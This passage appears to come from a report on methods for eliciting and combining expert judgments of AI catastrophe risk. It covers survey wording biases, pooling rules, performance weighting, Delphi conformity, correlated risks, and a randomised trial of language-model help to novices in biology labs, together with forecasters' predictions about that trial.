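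The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, because estimates of current damage from some of the risks were already above $10 billion. But they left the level below, "severe", ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. They judged that a sixth level would make the task harder without adding much precision. I think they underestimated the problem. An expert might see a 25% chance of a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion and a 5% chance of a larger one. Her probability of catastrophe would be 5% if she counted losses in the gap as severe and 30% if she counted them as catastrophic. The study's reference level of 10% lies between the two, and the researchers warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

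The scale also gives amounts of money without a time period. One expert wrote that, even with mitigations, it would be a struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, the cost over five years is $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the scale, but the cost for a single year falls into the gap.

Another expert asked whether "harm" meant all the damage AI does or only the damage that wouldn't have happened without it. The example was a statistical formula for kidney function that overestimates how healthy some groups' kidneys are, so that patients miss out on transplants and die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance may not cover, the formula may have caused few extra deaths. A regulator deciding whether to restrict such a system needs to know the extra damage, but the panel's answers may mix the two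 measures.

### Comparing studies with different definitions

Saeri and colleagues report average probabilities of catastrophe as high as 21.5% for single risks. They also cite estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030 from forecasting tournaments, but say the figures are hard to compare because the tournaments' threshold was 800 million deaths.

The effect of the definition can be estimated roughly, because disasters generally become rarer as they get bigger. If the chance of exceeding a death toll falls in proportion to the square root of the toll, 800 million deaths are about 28 times less likely than one million. If it falls in proportion to the toll itself, they are 800 times less likely. A forecaster who gives 10% to a million deaths would then give 800 million deaths 0.35% in the first case and 0.0125% in the second, which is almost exactly the tournaments' range. The definition could therefore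 account for the whole gap, even before allowing for the financial route to catastrophe, though some of the gap is probably real disagreement, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Nobody can tell from these two sets of figures how far the groups disagree.

The same caution applies to comparisons that favour the study. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". The question they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The study's threshold for deaths is a thousand times higher, at 1 million, and its threshold for losses is half as high, at $100 billion. Agreement within an order of magnitude is also a loose standard, since an estimate of 10% would meet it against any figure from 1% to 100%.

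Neil Thompson, who supervised the study, told MIT Sloan that nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate risks at the 10% level. He may well be right about a 10% risk of a million deaths. But safety rules in those industries typically limit the chance of a specified failure in one reactor or aircraft, while the panel judged broad categories of harm, including financial losses, across the world over five years.

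### Descriptions and boxes

Experts also read a short description of each risk, and the descriptions may have affected their answers. Only two of the 24 descriptions, those of dangerous capabilities and of weapons and cyberattacks, contain the phrase "mass harm". Among the five risks with the highest mean severity, these two also have the highest probabilities of catastrophe. They would be obvious candidates for the top under any wording, but an expert who reads that a risk includes using weapons "to cause mass harm" may assume that the mass harm happens and estimate only how bad it would be. The description of competitive dynamics, which had the fourth-highest probability of catastrophe of the five, mentions unsafe and error-prone systems but no particular amount of damage.

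The number of boxes can matter as well. People who are unsure how to divide probability among several boxes tend to stay too close to an even split, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). With five levels of severity, an even split puts 20% on catastrophe. Suppose an expert would say 2% if catastrophe were the only thing she had to estimate, but the five boxes pull her a quarter of the way toward an even split. Her answer becomes

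0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%

An effect of this size would alone be enough to keep every risk above 5%, and all 24 stayed above that level in the scenario with mitigations. The organisers of a future study could check for it by asking half the panel to estimate only the probability of catastrophe.

One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", is about harm to AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten areas of harm covered this, so the researchers told experts to use the human rights column and adjust it. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The researchers therefore left this risk out of the main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

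### Statements that invite agreement

In their survey, Uuk and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed or disagreed that a measure "would effectively reduce" each risk. Some people tend to agree with any statement, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence.

Suppose 20% of a panel agree with every statement, and of the others, 60% think that audits work and 40% think that they don't. Then 68% of the panel (20% + 0.8 × 60%) will agree that audits work, and 52% (20% + 0.8 × 40%) will agree that audits do *not* work, so a majority endorses each of two opposite statements. Organisers can spot this by using both versions, because the two shares add up to 120%. If nobody is neutral, the extra 20% is the share of people who agree with everything.

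Uuk and colleagues worded every statement in favour of the measure, so their data don't allow this check. The bias may be smaller among specialists than among the public, and it can't explain why agreement on some measures varied so much from one risk to another. It matters more when support is judged against a fixed threshold. The study set its threshold at 60%, and third-party audits got 62% in the area where their support was lowest. If one expert in ten agreed out of habit, support among the rest was 58%, below the threshold. The effectiveness ratings at the earlier conference avoided this problem because participants had no statement to agree with.

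The study's feasibility figures come from the same question, in which experts could choose "not feasible" instead of giving a rating. An expert might think that unlearning, which removes a dangerous ability from a trained model, would be very effective if anyone could do it reliably. She could report that it would work or that it isn't feasible yet, but not both. The instructions made this harder by asking experts to assume that each measure was well executed and also to say if nobody could yet execute it well. An unticked box is only weak evidence that an expert considered feasibility. A separate feasibility question, with answers of "yes", "no" and "don't know", would have been clearer.

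### A list that somebody else wrote

In the study's table of measures, "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" have the same description: telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models. That description fits transparent governance, but a safety case is normally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the experts saw the same description for both measures, none of them rated safety cases in this usual sense.

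The appendix reproduces the main questions but not the descriptions that accompanied them, so it doesn't show which wording the experts read. Their comments suggest that one description was misprinted. Several worried that companies would abuse an exception for "proprietary information" when sharing safety cases, but the printed description contains no such exception, so they had probably read a different text.

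Other descriptions were changed on purpose. At the conference, "transparent governance structures" meant disclosing decisions to the public, but in the later table it meant disclosing them to a regulator. The description of intolerable risk thresholds was changed to require that a third party set them, which one conference participant had said was what would make them effective. These changes may be improvements, but two percentages under the same name can now refer to different measures.

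Experts can also support a measure more easily if it is on the list. Uuk and colleagues had dropped labels for AI-generated content after the conference, but experts in the main survey wrote in roughly 90 proposals, including watermarking (one way to label such content), export controls, on-site inspections and citizen panels. Someone who proposes a measure unprompted has shown more interest in it than someone who ticks a box, but there is no way to know how many of the other experts would have agreed.

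The answers also depend on how finely the organisers divide the list. Four of the 27 measures let outsiders examine the model or the company's tests: audits, external assessment of testing, and two kinds of researcher access. Internal governance is a single entry, though it has five components, from ethics boards to chief risk officers. An expert who picked ten measures at random would on average give 15% of her picks to outside scrutiny and 4% to internal governance. If the organisers had merged the four outside-scrutiny measures and split internal governance into its five components, the list would have had 28 entries, and the figures would have been 4% and 18%. The experts' written comments are evidence that they value outside scrutiny, but a count of how often each theme appears in their lists of ten would be much weaker evidence.

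### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

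The experts in Murray and colleagues' malware workshop saw a more relevant number, the baseline of 25% without a language model. For the weakest model, two of them answered 25.5%, which is hard to explain except as a small addition to the baseline. The organisers had a good reason to supply it, because the experts all needed the same starting point for their answers to show what the model adds.

Nobody knows what the experts would have said if the baseline had been 10% instead of 25%. If they think a model adds 10 percentage points whatever the starting point, the chance of success doubles from 10% to 20%, but rises by only 40% from 25% to 35%. The expected loss in the risk model would change in the same proportion. If the experts think in proportions instead, they would also raise a 10% baseline by 40%, to 14%. Anchoring would produce a third pattern. Experts who privately believe the chance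 is 45%, but whose answers are pulled halfway toward the baseline, would answer 27.5% after seeing 10% and 35% after seeing 25%. Organisers could distinguish these cases by giving different baselines to randomly chosen halves of a larger panel, and telling everyone afterwards that the baselines differed.

### Unpacking

People often judge an event more likely when its parts are spelled out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. For some participants, they removed branches, such as problems with the ignition, so that those causes fell under "all other problems". These participants should have raised their estimate for that category by the total probability of the missing causes, but they raised it by far less, and so did experienced mechanics.

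Tversky and Derek Koehler turned this finding into a formula in *Support Theory* (1994). A person's probability for A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Spelling out the parts of A can only leave its support the same or increase it. Suppose an expert considers whether a cyberattack will close a hospital for a week. "A cyberattack" has a support of 2 and "no such attack" has 18, so she says 10%. Then she reads "a cyberattack, whether through ransomware, a dishonest employee or a hacked supplier". Each route brings its own evidence to mind, with supports of 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The total is now 3, and she says 3/21, or about 14%, although the event is the same.

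If an expert gives a higher figure after seeing a list of routes to a harm, that figure isn't necessarily the biased one, because the list may have reminded her of a real route she had forgotten. For a regulator, the practical danger is comparing a risk described in detail with one described vaguely. For example, the description of dangerous capabilities names eight abilities, from deception to self-proliferation, while the one for environmental harm gives only energy use and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware.

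Dividing AI risk into 24 categories is also a form of unpacking. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn against combining the figures in this way, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. A direct question about the chance of any AI catastrophe would have been a useful check. The answer should be at least 21.5%, the panel's average for dangerous capabilities alone. A lower answer would mean that the separate figures were too high or the overall one too low.

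### Testing questions before and during a study

Organisers can measure the effect of wording directly by giving each half of a panel a different version, but a small panel will reveal only large effects. With 76 experts, each version gets 38 answers, and agreement has to differ by around 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Judging by the published interval for catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks in the study by Saeri and colleagues, a split there would reveal only effects of about 12 points or more. Organisers can therefore test alternative wordings on a larger group of less specialised people first, and split the expert panel only on the one or two definitions that matter most. If the versions still give different results, they should publish both.

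Think-aloud interviews, in which participants say what they are thinking as they answer, reveal misreadings that no statistic would show. Saeri and colleagues found the low financial threshold this way in their pilot. They apparently missed other problems, since experts in the main study still asked what counted as harm. With six participants, the chance that at least one misreads a question is 88% if three in ten people misread it, but only 47% if one in ten does. The organisers would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance of finding the rarer misreading.

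Several participants told Uuk and colleagues that they would have liked specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, or a group outside government fine-tuning a model for malicious purposes. With a scenario, experts judge a measure against the same threat. Filtering, for instance, might stop the group while it uses the company's service but do nothing about a state with its own copy of the model. However, detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely, since every added condition also has to happen. Experts who estimate the probability of a vivid scenario should therefore also estimate the probability of the broader event, and check that the second estimate is at least as high.

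## How are many answers combined into one result?

Even when every expert has understood the question in the same way, the organisers still have to choose a rule for combining the answers, and the choice can change the result several times over. Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI-related disaster at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Organisers commonly use one of these rules:

- The mean, or linear pool, is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Here it is 7.3%.
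- The median is the answer in the middle of the ordered list, which is 1%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, the organisers turn each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability, o/(1 + o). This gives about 1.4%.

If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 73,000 by the mean, 10,000 by the median and 14,000 by the geometric mean of odds. An agency that acts on any risk above 5% would act only if it used the mean.

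### One unusual answer

The rules differ most in how they respond to an expert who is far from the rest. In this table, only one of the five answers changes at a time:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 7.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| The highest rises from 30% to 60% | 13.3% | 1% | 1.9% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 7.3% | 1% | 0.4% |

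One alarmed expert can nearly double the arithmetic mean, and one very confident sceptic can cut the geometric mean of odds by three-quarters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this sensitivity to low forecasts as a reason to use the geometric mean. An expert may have excellent grounds for a very low forecast, yet it hardly affects the arithmetic mean. A single extreme answer has little effect on the median, whether it is a typing error or a well-founded warning. Even if 51 experts say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%.

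A single answer of zero makes the geometric result zero, so organisers have to replace zeros with some small number. Suppose half a panel says 10% and the other half says 0%. Replacing each zero with 0.5% gives a result of 2.3%, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 0.3%, though nothing the experts said justifies either replacement.

The choice of rule matters less when all the answers are well away from 0 and 1. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a meteorologist whose three models give hurricane probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 31%, a difference that would change few governors' preparations. The rules' results differ most when estimates are small and spread over several orders of magnitude, as estimates of AI catastrophes often are.

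Saeri and colleagues report means. Their 21.5% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities averages the answers of 120 experts, but very different sets of answers could produce the same mean. If 90 experts had said 5% and 30 had said 70%, the mean would be about 21%, the geometric mean of odds 12% and the median 5%. The researchers have published their data, so an authority can check the spread of answers before relying on the figure.

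### When each rule is correct

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the right probability. The mean is right when the answers describe alternative possibilities, of which only one applies. Suppose two engineers inspect a dam. One thinks a crack goes all the way through and puts the chance of failure this winter at 20%. The other thinks the crack is superficial and puts it at one in a billion. If they are equally likely to be right about the crack, the chance of failure is 10%, high enough that people downstream should leave. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 1 in 63,000, which would wrongly suggest that they could stay.

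Multiplying the odds is right when the experts have independent evidence about the same event and started from the same prior probability (their probability before seeing the evidence). The geometric mean of odds falls between these cases. It is exact, for example, when two experts start from a prior of 50% and have independent evidence, but each overstates the strength of their evidence by a factor of two in log-odds.

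The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. This is close to the situation with the dam. Averaging the probabilities, as the essay recommends, gives 5.5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

Arithmetic means also have a practical advantage for severity scales, because the combined probability of one level doesn't depend on how the other levels are divided. Suppose two experts each put 20% on catastrophe. The first puts 70% on severe harm and 10% on minor harm, and the second does the reverse. Taking the geometric mean for each level and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a 27% chance of catastrophe. Merging the two lower levels before the calculation brings it back to 20%. The arithmetic mean gives 20% either way.

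Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophes is about which view of the world is correct, such as whether skill at hacking exercises carries over to real attacks. This is a reason to use the mean, especially for a regulator that wants to estimate expected harm. But the mean gives a careless answer of 60% as much weight as a considered one, so the organisers should read the reasons behind the highest answers before relying on it.

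### Extremising

If five forecasters each say 60%, the combined probability may be well above 60%. Suppose they all started from 50% and each then found a different piece of evidence that raised the odds from 1 to 1.5. Someone who had all five pieces would have odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is a probability of 88%. If all five had instead read the same newspaper article, the combined probability would still be 60%.

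Extremising means pushing a combined forecast away from the starting point to make up for this. A common method is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), this can help because each expert's forecast already gives some weight to the prior, so an average counts the prior several times and stays too close to it.

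They also explain why extremising can hurt. The more information the experts share, the less new evidence their combined answers contain, and sometimes the average should even move back toward the prior. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise concludes that extremising is likely to help most when forecasters share little or no information. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because the team's members already use nearly all of the same evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, for one type of average, a small push toward 0 or 1 is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it.

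For rare harms, it may not even be clear which way to push. Some researchers measure extremeness from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues measure it from the prior. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both put a disaster at 1%. The correct combined odds are their two odds multiplied together and divided by the prior odds:

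| Prior probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

If the prior is 0.1%, both experts have found reasons for alarm, and together their answers justify more alarm than either does alone, but if the prior is 5%, both have found reasons for reassurance. Nobody knows the right prior for an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so the same two answers could justify a result almost a thousand times higher or lower, depending on the prior.

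Organisers can estimate how far to extremise when they have many past forecasts with known outcomes. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their method to forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars. An AI risk panel has no such record. Its members have also read much of the same literature and, after a Delphi exercise, each other's arguments. Extremising may be useful for short-term questions about AI, but there is little reason to apply it to a panel's estimates of catastrophe.

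### Cooke's classical model

So far, every expert has had equal weight. Performance weighting gives more to those who do well on test questions. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991):

1. The organisers add test questions to the study, often ten or more. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, so that she thinks there is a 90% chance that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest.
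2. They calculate a calibration score. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of true answers should fall below her lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones, the mismatch over N questions is 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the organisers read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
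3. They calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that the expert's interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The organisers average this over all questions.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets a weight of zero, and the organisers usually set the cut-off where the combined result does best on the test questions. They then rescale the weights to add up to 1 and take a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

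The calibration score usually decides the weights because it changes so quickly. Here are the scores for an expert who answers 20 test questions, if her misses and hits fall equally on both sides:

| True answers outside her 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

Suppose one expert's ranges miss the true answer four times and have an information score of 1, while another's miss it eight times and have an information score of 2. The first expert gets 98% of the weight, even though the second gave much narrower ranges. This penalty is harsh but intentional, because narrow ranges that often miss the truth are worse than useless to a decision-maker.

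The main evidence for the model comes from Abigail Colson and Cooke's *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), which covers 33 studies. When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies, but this was an easy test because the weights were chosen to do well on those questions. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest, performance weights won in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in 26 or more studies about once in a thousand times.

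Performance weighting's advantage came from its narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, it was less well calibrated than equal weighting but about twice as informative, which gave it a higher combined score. A regulator more worried about surprises than vagueness might reasonably prefer equal weighting's wider, better-calibrated ranges. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen had earlier tested Cooke's method on 14 studies, leaving out one test question at a time, and found no significant advantage over equal weighting. Cooke also helped to evaluate his own method, which is common in a small field but makes independent tests more valuable.

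A little luck can also raise an expert's influence seventeenfold, since two questions make the difference between a score of 0.006 and one of 0.10 in the table above. One or two people often end up with most of the weight, which defeats part of the purpose of having a panel. The method also assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the questions that matter.

### Test questions for harms without precedent

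That last assumption is hardest to defend for unprecedented harms, although organisers can find questions with known answers on related subjects. Cybersecurity experts could estimate how many ransomware attacks a national agency recorded last quarter, or how many weeks hospitals take to fix a known software flaw. Biologists could estimate the results of a laboratory trial before publication. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panels on AI systems' scores in hacking exercises, and human experts could answer the same questions.

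These questions would test whether an expert gives sensible ranges for uncertain quantities, but not whether she can judge how a new ability turns into a catastrophe. A realistic number of questions also can't show whether someone's very small probabilities are right. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is still a 5% chance that none of them happens. Telling her apart from someone whose 1% should have been 0.1% would take hundreds of resolved questions, which no panel has time for.

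Performance weights are therefore more suitable for the individual steps of a risk model, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for the probability of a whole catastrophe. In the ransomware study described earlier, experts also disagreed most about those quantities, so good weights could make the biggest difference there. The organisers would need separate test questions for each kind of step, because an expert on malware may know little about what an attack costs a company. They should also publish the result with equal weights. The choice of weights matters only if the two results are far apart, and readers then need to know which experts caused the difference.

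### Agreement and conformity in Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, the experts do some of the combining themselves when they revise their answers. The spread of answers can shrink by the last round without anyone learning anything. Suppose five experts say 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%, and each then moves halfway to the mean of 20%. The new answers run from 12.5% to 35%, half the original spread, so the panel looks more certain, but the mean is still 20% and no more accurate than before.

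In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students the same factual questions about Switzerland several times. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. These students saw only numbers, whereas Delphi participants usually also see reasons, and a good reason can justify changing an answer.

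The comments that Saeri and colleagues published show some signs of real reflection. One expert raised the responsibility rating for governance actors, arguing that only they can set binding standards. Others used the feedback to disagree, including one who objected that the "consensus view" on who is responsible for security flaws "doesn't reflect reality". These are selected excerpts, so they can't show how common either behaviour was.

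The procedure could also have influenced the experts. In the third round, they saw an AI-written summary above their colleagues' comments on AI misalignment. It included the claim that "skepticism dominates" on whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough. Such a description of the majority view can push everyone who reads it in the same direction. The pre-filled answers made it easier for experts to leave their answers unchanged, so an answer that stayed the same for three rounds may mean that the expert held a firm opinion or was in a hurry.

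A group can also appear to converge because some experts drop out between rounds. If five experts say 10%, three say 20% and two say 60%, the mean is 23%. If the two who said 60% then leave, the mean falls to 14% and the spread shrinks, although nobody has changed their mind. Of Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds, so comparisons between rounds should include only experts who answered in every round compared.

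The cleanest way to separate persuasion from conformity is to randomly assign experts to different kinds of feedback. Before answering again, one group could see only the other experts' figures, another only their reasons, and a third neither. If answers converge as much in the first group as in the second, the convergence is probably conformity. The third group would show how much experts change their answers just from having more time to think.

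A smaller study could split its panel into two groups that exchange arguments but never see each other's numbers. One group might start with an average of 10% and the other with 16%. If good arguments are changing the members' estimates, the two averages should move closer together. If each group settles around its own starting average, its members are probably following each other. The two groups in Murray and colleagues' malware workshop were too small for this test.

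### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Organisers sometimes need to combine estimates for different risks as well as answers from different experts. The 85% chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 risks at 10% each, mentioned earlier, holds only if the risks are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that all 18 happened together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, but they note that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

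Without information on how the risks are related, arithmetic gives only very wide limits on the chance that at least one of them occurs. As Tammet and colleagues explain, that chance can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of all the probabilities. For 18 risks at 10% each, the lower limit is 10%, and the sum is 180%, so the upper limit is 100%.

A common cause can put the chance of at least one catastrophe almost anywhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly in general, in which case each risk has a 40% chance of becoming a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2.5% chance. Every risk is still at 10% overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 49%. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every case, but a common cause makes them more likely to happen together, and emergency services would have to prepare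 very differently for that than for catastrophes that come one at a time.

Two risks can also depend on the same condition. Suppose catastrophes from dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and from weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) both require an AI system that can design weapons, and that there is a 50% chance of such a system by 2030. If nothing else connects them, the chance of at least one is

0.215 + 0.210 − (0.215 × 0.210)/0.5 = 33%

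The combined risk would be 38% with no shared condition, and 21.5% if every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe. Tammet and colleagues' formula works for two risks. With three or more, the organisers need to know which conditions each risk depends on, because knowing how much each pair overlaps is not enough.

A future panel could answer a direct question about the probability of any AI catastrophe, along with a few conditional questions, such as how likely a weapons catastrophe would be if competitive dynamics had already caused a catastrophe. Answering them would take each expert a few minutes and would give a regulator far more information than multiplying the published averages.

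### How firm is a ranking of measures?

Rankings look more precise than the percentages behind them. If 70% of 76 respondents agree that a measure would work, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/76) = 10 percentage points

Even if Uuk and colleagues' panel had been a random sample, a margin of that size would make many of the 27 places in their ranking uncertain. If all 27 measures had the same true support of 65% and the sampling errors were independent, the top measure in a sample of 76 would typically come out about 22 points above the bottom one by chance. True support surely differs between the real measures, but chance has probably raised the score of whichever one comes first in a survey.

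When the same experts rate two measures, judging whether the gap between them could be due to chance requires knowing how many experts agreed with only one of the two. Suppose 53 experts agree with audits and 45 with filtering, a gap of about 10 points. If ten agree only with audits and two only with filtering, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If those numbers are 20 and 12, the gap is the same, but chance could easily explain it. Uuk and colleagues' charts show the percentage for each measure but not how many experts agreed with only one of a pair.

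Organisers can show how uncertain a ranking is by resampling the panel thousands of times, as Saeri and colleagues did for their intervals, and ranking the measures again each time. They could then report, for example, that a measure came between third and eleventh in 95% of the samples. A regulator would see that there is a group of leading measures but that none is clearly first.

The ranking also depends on whether the organisers count levels of agreement or top-ten choices. A measure that every expert considers the eleventh best could have 100% agreement and appear in no expert's top ten. Levels of agreement are therefore better for discarding weak measures, while counts of top-ten choices better show which measures experts would keep if they could not have them all. When the two rankings differ, as they did in the study, publishing both is more honest than merging them into one list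 of priorities.

The combined result also depends on who is on the panel. By the published percentages, Uuk and colleagues' sample had about 29 specialists in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 8 in critical infrastructure. If 80% of the safety specialists and 40% of everyone else chose a measure, its total would be 55%, or 48% if each of the five fields counted equally. Neither weighting is obviously correct. An authority responsible for power grids may care most about the infrastructure specialists' answers, but eight people are too few for a precise estimate. If six of them chose a measure, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%.

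The study's chart of top-ten choices is coloured by field, but the researchers warn that the length of each coloured segment depends partly on how many specialists from that field took part. A table showing the share of each field's specialists who chose each measure would remove this effect.

### What to publish with the summary figure

The most useful addition is the full set of anonymous answers. In the example at the start of this section, a reader who sees all five forecasts can tell that the 7.3% depends on one person, and can then read that person's reasons. If a group is so small that readers could identify its members, the organisers can instead publish the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles and the number of answers.

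They should also choose the pooling rule before they see the answers and explain why it suits the question. Otherwise, someone can pick the rule that gives the figure they want, such as the mean for a high figure or the median for a low one. Different quantities may need different rules. Lorenz and Fritz, for example, used the mean for single values and the median for skewed distributions. They can also report the result under the other common rules in one extra line.

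The same applies to definitions of consensus. Saeri and colleagues require more than 60% of answers to be exactly on the median in their methods section, but more than 50% in their supplement. A rating with 55% of answers on the median would meet only the supplement's threshold. For Delphi studies, readers also need the first-round answers, the number of people who left after each round, and the exact feedback the experts saw, including any machine-written summaries.

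## How accurate have such judgments been?

Nobody can yet score a panel's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Researchers can, however, check forecasts of near-term events, such as AI systems' test scores next year, and of intermediate steps, such as whether a beginner using a language model can carry out a laboratory procedure. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that long-run forecasts are harder to check because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good near-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

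In most checks so far, AI systems passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected. But in the one large laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much the systems would help people.

### A laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and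 OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people without language models completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 people with them (5.2%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the procedures. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

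The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. An official deciding about a 2026 model can use the trial as a baseline, but it doesn't show that the newer model is safe.

### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups:

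| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for people with language models were clearly too high. If their true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer of the 77 people would have succeeded in about one trial in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, this would have happened in about one trial in 280. The 12% forecast for the other group is compatible with the result, since at that rate five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time.

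Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, also overestimated how often beginners would succeed. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the procedures proved much harder for beginners than pilot tests and expert consultations had suggested. They cite social science research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated treatment effects.

It is less clear which group of forecasters was best. The institute tested the differences between groups and found none significant at the usual 5% level. The closest was between virologists and everyone else in their forecasts of the success of people with language models (p = 0.065). When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples, so this order is likely but far from certain.

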